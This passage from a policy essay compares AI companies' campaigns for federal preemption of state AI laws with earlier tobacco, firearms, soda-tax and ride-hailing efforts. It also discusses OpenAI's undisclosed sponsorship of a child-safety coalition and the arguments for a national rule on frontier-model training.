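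The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition fits the label best. It grew out of a fight over chatbots in California. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a child-safety bill that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had co-sponsored the bill, then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January 2026 the two announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports, so OpenAI's support for the measure was public from the start.

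The coalition then asked child-safety groups to endorse its proposals. The *San Francisco Standard* reported that the coalition's emails and website did not mention OpenAI, which was paying for all of its work. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* quotes one nonprofit's leader calling the emails "pretty misleading". Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* calls the coalition a front group founded by OpenAI's lawyers.

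State records confirm the connection, but they also show that it was not entirely secret. In OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form filed with California that January, the committee's name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI", so anyone who checked the register could have seen the sponsor two months before the controversy. The tobacco companies' front group for Proposition 188 had a similar legal name and left the revealing part out of its advertising. Disclosure only to a state office does little for the people a group is asking for help. On that basis, the coalition fits the definition, at least in its dealings with the groups it approached. The claim that OpenAI supplied all the money rests on the newspaper's reporting, not on the form.

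The omission mattered because an advocate who knew that OpenAI had sponsored the measure would have read its section on lawsuits more carefully. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined other groups in a March letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The groups argued that its protections for children were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. At least two organisations withdrew their support after they learned that OpenAI was the sponsor.

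## How well the tobacco and firearms record predicts AI politics

At the end of 2023, before any state had passed a broad AI law, someone who knew the tobacco and gun histories could have made at least seven predictions about AI companies. The table compares those predictions with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Prediction | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After a lower government acts, the industry goes to a higher one | Borne out | Companies asked the White House for preemption within a year of Colorado's act |
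| A weak standard comes packaged with the ceiling | Failed | The 2025 moratorium had no standard, and the FRONTIER Act's is stricter than California's in most respects |
| Sponsors hide | Failed | Companies and their super PACs campaigned mostly in the open, apart from a few side projects |
| Money sways legislators | Undecided | Congress has passed no preemption law, and private influence leaves little trace |
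| Opponents split over a compromise | Borne out | Consumer and safety groups disagreed about the FRONTIER Act |
| The industry next seeks immunity from lawsuits | Borne out | Legislators introduced bills in Congress, California and Illinois, though none became law |
| Preemption, once passed, lasts a decade or more | Undecided | No federal law overrides state AI laws yet |

Three of the seven predictions came true, two failed and two are still open. This probably overstates how useful the older record was, because anyone writing such a list in 2026 knows the outcomes and may choose predictions to suit them. Someone who knew nothing about the tobacco and firearms campaigns might also have predicted two of the successes, because most industries that dislike a rule appeal to a higher authority and most coalitions argue over compromises.

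Still, critics of the AI industry split much as tobacco's critics had. According to Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of the advocacy group Secure AI Now called the FRONTIER Act "the strongest federal frontier bill to date", though he conceded that it was not perfect. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the clause overriding state safeguards. California's health groups had likewise divided over AB 13, disagreeing about how much protection would justify a limit on stricter laws.

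The immunity prediction was more specific, so it deserves more credit, but its timing was wrong. Gun groups won federal immunity after two decades of state preemption, whereas the first federal AI immunity bill appeared in June 2025, while the Senate was still debating the moratorium. The prediction is also a poor guide to what Congress might pass. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies, which would normally expose them to more liability. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that senators might not introduce a bill before the election.

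The result on hidden sponsors is the most likely to change, because much of the proof against cigarette makers came from internal papers that became public only years later. Someone judging the tobacco campaign in 1990 from public material would have seen restaurant associations and smokers' groups, and might have concluded that the industry was fairly open.

The evidence on money is thin for both industries. Crypto and AI super PACs did badly in competitive races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that they won every safe seat they spent on. The election results provide little evidence about whether members who won those seats with the industry's help will be receptive to it.

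### Where AI departed from the pattern

Cigarette makers and gun groups did most of their work in state legislatures, where they usually needed only a simple majority and where a loss in one state did not undo a win in another. They could win preemption laws in thirty or forty states over a decade. AI companies went to Congress first, where an ordinary bill needs sixty votes in the Senate and each attempt draws national attention and mobilizes every opponent at once.

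Opponents of AI preemption were also stronger than the cities that opposed tobacco and firearms preemption. A city has no vote in the legislature that takes away its powers, but each state has two senators in Congress, as well as a governor and an attorney general. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the moratorium.

AI companies had little reason to start in state legislatures, because there were few local AI rules to override. State victories would also have helped them less. Thirty friendly legislatures protected cigarette sales in thirty states, but a frontier developer that won in thirty states and lost in California would have gained very little, because it trains one model for the whole country and California's law would still apply to it. A single federal law is therefore more valuable to AI companies than it was to cigarette makers, and harder to get.

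The FRONTIER Act did not contain the predicted weak standard, partly because California and New York had frontier laws of their own by 2026 and a federal bill needed votes from Democrats who supported such laws. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the bill, said he had backed the earlier draft to develop a better one, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. He defended the result as uniform safety standards in place of a fifty-state patchwork. Coming from a state that already had a safety law, he could hardly have accepted a weaker national standard.

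The AI industry is also divided. Cigarette makers sometimes disagreed about tactics, as R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris did over Proposition 188, but none of them funded the campaign against it. Anthropic, by contrast, is the largest known donor to Public First's nonprofit arm. Stan reports that after the November election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

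AI companies have no equivalent of the NRA's members. Many people use AI products, but few seem likely to choose a candidate because that candidate opposes state AI laws.

### Soda taxes

Two industries are a small sample, and other industries have since used the same strategy. Pagán and colleagues found that between 2009 and 2018, the number of states barring local paid sick leave laws rose from one to 23, and the number barring some local food and nutrition rules rose from seven to 19. Among the food and nutrition rules, soda taxes are a useful test because researchers have studied them with the tobacco campaign in mind.

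Between 2014 and 2017, seven American cities taxed sugary drinks, beginning with Berkeley. Beverage companies responded by asking states to ban such taxes. *State Preemption* (Crosbie, Pomeranz and colleagues, 2021) examines eight states where this led to a serious fight. Arizona, California, Michigan and Washington banned local soda taxes. Attempts in Illinois, New Mexico, Oregon and Pennsylvania failed.

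The researchers used a framework that two of them had built from the tobacco record and found all four of its tactics: front groups, lobbying, preemption clauses inserted into other measures, and legal threats. Researchers who start with a list of tactics are fairly likely to find them, but the details here are hard to dispute. The industry spent at least $50 million on the eight campaigns, largely through its trade association and groups with names like "Yes to Affordable Groceries". In New Mexico, someone added the preemption clause to a 300-page bill on other taxes at the last minute, and many legislators did not know it was there.

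Two of the seven predictions are less accurate. Arizona and Michigan banned local soda taxes before any city in either state had one, so the industry did not always wait for a lower government to act. The bans also came without even a weak statewide substitute. According to Fortune, no state has ever approved a statewide soda tax.

In 2018 California banned new local soda taxes through 2030 in a bargain with the beverage industry. The industry had paid to gather signatures for a ballot measure that would have required a two-thirds vote for every new local tax, including taxes for libraries and public safety. Just before the deadline for putting the measure on the ballot, the industry's lobbyists offered to withdraw it in exchange for the ban, which became law within five days. The unions had opposed the industry until then, but they preferred the ban to a measure that threatened funding for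 public services. Existing taxes in Berkeley, San Francisco and two other cities stayed in place.

Cigarette makers had asked voters for preemption through a ballot measure and lost badly. The beverage companies used a ballot measure as a threat, so they never had to win the vote. An AI company could make the same kind of threat in California, where qualifying a measure costs a few million dollars and OpenAI has already filed one on children's safety.

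The ban also threatened the sales-tax revenue of any city that defied it. A group in Stockton had collected 6,000 signatures for a soda tax but gave up after learning that 35 percent of the city's budget came from sales and use taxes, according to the legal news service Courthouse News. A judge struck down the penalty in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. Santa Cruz voters then passed a soda tax in 2024 despite the ban.

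Industry groups sued over Santa Cruz's tax on sugary drinks. On June 29, 2026, a Sacramento judge ruled that state law does not stop cities with their own charters from taxing these drinks, according to ChangeLab Solutions' *A Victory for Local Voters and SSB Taxes* (2026). Lookout Santa Cruz, a local news site, reports that the city expects an appeal. If the ruling stands, a state ban meant to last about 12 years will have lost much of its force after eight, somewhat sooner than the average of 11 years to repeal given in *Preemption in tobacco control*. But the case depended on California's unusually strong protection for charter cities, so it is weak evidence about Arizona or Michigan.

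Voters in Washington and Oregon decided on soda tax bans on the same day in November 2018. In Washington, the industry spent about $22.4 million to its opponents' $126,000 and won. In Oregon, the opponents received a $2.1 million gift and the industry lost. The two measures were different, and two states are too few to establish a rule. Still, the contrast fits Proposition 188, where opponents had far less money than the industry but enough to tell voters who was paying for the campaign.

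### Ride-hailing

Uber and Lyft won state preemption faster than any industry before them. The first state law overriding local authority over ride-hailing dates from 2013, and by May 2017, 37 states had overridden some or all of that authority, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017). Mobility Lab, a transport research group, reports a later count from the same institute of 33 states with outright preemption and seven with partial preemption by August 2017. A third count, from early 2018, was 41 states.

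The count of 41 comes from *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018). Two labour groups hostile to the companies published it, but it draws on lobbying records, legislators' emails and interviews. In its account, the companies typically entered a city without permission, built up a base of riders, and then treated the city's attempt to regulate them as a crisis that the state had to solve. Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states in 2016. It wrote or co-wrote the first drafts of bills in Oregon and Ohio.

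Uber's greatest advantage was its customers. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018) found in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* that Uber often mobilised large numbers of riders and drivers to lobby cities and states on its behalf. They add that neither group had much power of its own, and that both were heard mainly when their interests matched those of Uber or its rivals. Uber and Lyft could also put pressure on a city by leaving it. Both left Austin in 2016 after voters refused to drop fingerprint checks for drivers, and returned the next year after the Texas legislature overrode the city.

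The tobacco record predicted parts of this well. Most of the state laws, like the clean indoor air acts of the 1980s, combined light statewide rules with limits on cities. Many also defined drivers as independent contractors, which kept them from claiming a minimum wage or unemployment insurance. This protected the companies from a large class of legal claims, though it was not liability immunity. The companies asked for it in the same bills as preemption.

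The ride-hailing companies, however, campaigned openly. Legislators listened to them because they were popular, and concealment hurt them when they tried it. In 2017, an Oregon bill that would have overridden Portland's rules failed after the public learned that Uber had used software to identify city inspectors and keep them from hailing rides.

The case for a single state law was reasonable, since a driver might want to pick up passengers in both San Antonio and Austin. But the Texas A&M institute found it unclear whether local rules had slowed ride-hailing companies' growth much. Most states left taxis under city control, so taxi and ride-hailing companies competing for the same passengers faced different rules.

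AI companies resemble Uber more than Philip Morris because their products are new and many people like them. But Uber riders noticed at once when a city's rules made the app stop working, while chatbot users would not notice state frontier laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The comparison with Uber would be much closer if a developer withheld a popular new model from California and blamed the state's law. Withholding it would be expensive because California is the most populous state, but it might produce the angry users that AI companies have so far lacked.

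### When Congress wrote a real rule

In all the cases so far, an industry wanted less regulation and asked a higher level of government for it. Congress has also preempted states for other reasons. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) find that when Congress divided authority over earlier technologies, it usually replaced state law with a substantive federal rule.

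| Subject | What prompted Congress | Federal rule | What states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel | Fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft in the 1950s | One federal system for the airspace from 1958; less economic regulation from 1978 | Matters such as airport zoning and claims for damaged luggage |
| Food labels | Many differing state bills in the late 1980s | Tough national labelling rules | Power to enforce the federal rules but not change them |
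| Car emissions | New York and Pennsylvania considering limits after California's | National emission limits | A waiver that only California could seek |
| Genetically modified food | Vermont's 2014 labelling law, with bills pending in about half the states | A far weaker labelling rule | No power to require their own labels |

In the car case, manufacturers opposed California's emission limits, then argued that Los Angeles smog was a special problem and that other states did not need to copy them. They asked for a national standard only when other large states began to act. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry could tolerate two sets of rules but not more. They think Congress is most likely to act when companies fear a growing number of state rules more than they fear a single federal rule, and before the state rules become entrenched.

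This history predicts the 2026 bills better than the tobacco record does. The FRONTIER Act is bipartisan, covers a fairly narrow subject and gives companies real duties, as most of the earlier laws did. The 2025 moratorium, which set no rules for companies, matches neither record.

In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought Colorado's broad act was unlikely to become a national model and might not survive in Colorado. The legislature replaced it eight months later. They also thought the frontier bills then pending in several states were similar enough that conflict was still mostly hypothetical, and the laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed share most of their text. If the car case is a guide, AI companies may not yet face enough conflicting rules to accept a strict federal law to escape them.

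The genetically modified food law fits the tobacco pattern instead, because an industry under pressure from one state got a weak federal rule that states could not exceed. But the case for that law was stronger than the case for the cigarette acts. Scientists broadly agreed that the food posed no extra risk, so a prominent label might have misled shoppers, whereas researchers had already linked smoking to lung cancer when Congress passed its mild warning.

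### What choosing winners does to the inference

Tobacco and guns are the standard examples of preemption campaigns because those campaigns succeeded. They help show how a successful campaign works, but they are poor evidence of how often campaigns succeed. If industries whose campaigns failed also hired lobbyists, drafted model bills and paid for front groups, those methods don't explain why tobacco and guns succeeded where others failed.

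The study of soda taxes has a version of this problem. Crosbie and colleagues included every state that passed a ban but left out failed attempts lasting less than six months, because these often happen out of sight and are hard to find. They made an exception for Oregon's failed attempt, which by their own dates lasted 141 days. The industry's success rate of four in eight is therefore too high. If the study missed four short failures, the true rate would be one in three. The rule also distorts their comparison of speed. Three of the bans passed in an average of 29 days, while the three failed bills in legislatures took an average of 334. The study could not have included a bill that failed in a month, so these averages don't show that a preemption bill has to move fast to win.

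The tobacco record looks different when counted by bill. Siegel and colleagues counted 26 bills containing preemption in the 1996 sessions, of which two became law, or one in 13. If each state had faced one such bill a year with that chance of passing, about 55 percent of the states, or 28, would have had a preemption law after ten years. That is close to the 30 states that had one in 1998. The real process was less regular, and 1996 was a bad year for the industry. But the arithmetic shows how a campaign that fails to pass most of its bills can still win preemption in most states, as long as those laws are hard to reverse.

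AI companies failed twice in 2025 to get federal preemption passed, in the budget package and the defence bill. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of success, both would fail 56 percent of the time. The two losses therefore don't show that the strategy can't work.

The Carnegie cases have the opposite bias. Fu and Phillips-Robins chose technologies on which Congress eventually settled the question, usually with a substantial law. They left out the cigarette act of 1965 and the gun immunity act of 2005, which would both weaken the claim that a serious federal rule normally comes with preemption.

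Neither the tobacco nor the firearms record includes a case where nobody won. Data privacy is probably the closest such case to AI. California passed a broad privacy law in 2018, and technology companies asked Congress for a single national one. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53–2 for a bipartisan bill that would have overridden most state privacy laws. The bill never reached the floor, partly because California's leaders did not want to lose their state's protections. Other states kept legislating, and many copied Virginia's milder law, much as New York later copied California's frontier law. Someone using privacy as a guide in 2023 would have predicted a long stalemate in Congress and a set of similar state laws. That describes the next three years better than a prediction based on tobacco or guns would have.

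### One rule for training models, and the reply

The best argument for a national rule applies to the development of frontier models. Fu and Phillips-Robins start from a common principle in the economics of federalism, that a decision belongs with the most local government that can manage it and that bears its full effects. A city's ban on smoking in bars mostly affects people in that city, but a state's rules on training a frontier model also affect people in other states. The developer pays the large cost of training once and then serves every state with the same model at little extra cost. If California's rules delay that model or make it more expensive, they affect people in Ohio, who had no vote in California.

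In the tobacco fights, preemption took a decision away from the people who had to breathe the smoke, so the usual argument for local democracy counted against it. For laws on model training, the same argument favors federal preemption, because a single state's law can effectively decide for the other 49 and only Congress represents them all.

Expertise is another reason to regulate AI federally. The federal government has the specialists on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and keeps some of what they know secret. Hiring people who can evaluate advanced models would also be easier for it than for fifty separate states.

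Harms cross state lines as well as costs. If a poorly tested model helped someone start an epidemic, people in states with strict laws would suffer along with everyone else. This is a reason for a national minimum, or floor. Only the spillover of costs supports a ceiling, so the case for a ceiling depends on how large those costs are.

The burdens of complying with different state AI laws seem small at present. A developer can meet the California, New York and Illinois laws together by using the shortest reporting deadline and paying for the audit that Illinois requires, because the three laws mostly require the same kinds of disclosure. This would no longer work if states began to require approval of models before release. If five states did so, a company would have to wait for the slowest one, and two states might demand opposite changes to the same model. The case for a federal ceiling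 therefore gets stronger as state laws move from disclosure towards control over what companies may release.

A single regulator can also fail. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that critics blame the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for slowing useful products, so companies hoping for lighter federal control may be disappointed. Safety advocates worry instead that a future administration could leave the responsible office without staff or decline to use its powers, and that states that had lost their own authority could do nothing about it.

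One safeguard is Bullock's test, that preemption should be no wider than the federal rules that come with it. There are precedents for this. States cannot set their own requirements for medical devices, but the federal rules on those devices are extremely detailed. Courts have blocked state laws on the radiation safety of nuclear plants, where federal regulation is just as thorough, but have left many other state laws on those plants alone. Under this test, supporters of broad preemption of state AI laws would have to accept broad federal AI regulation, which most of them do not want.

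The car emissions law suggests another safeguard against a weak federal regulator. It let one state with long experience apply for permission to set stricter rules, so manufacturers never faced more than two sets of rules. A similar waiver for AI would cost developers more than a federal ceiling with no exceptions. Choosing the state would also be contentious, because California is the obvious candidate and Republicans have complained for years that it makes policy for the rest of the country. But the waiver would leave one state able to respond to a new danger when Congress or the federal agency was slow to act.
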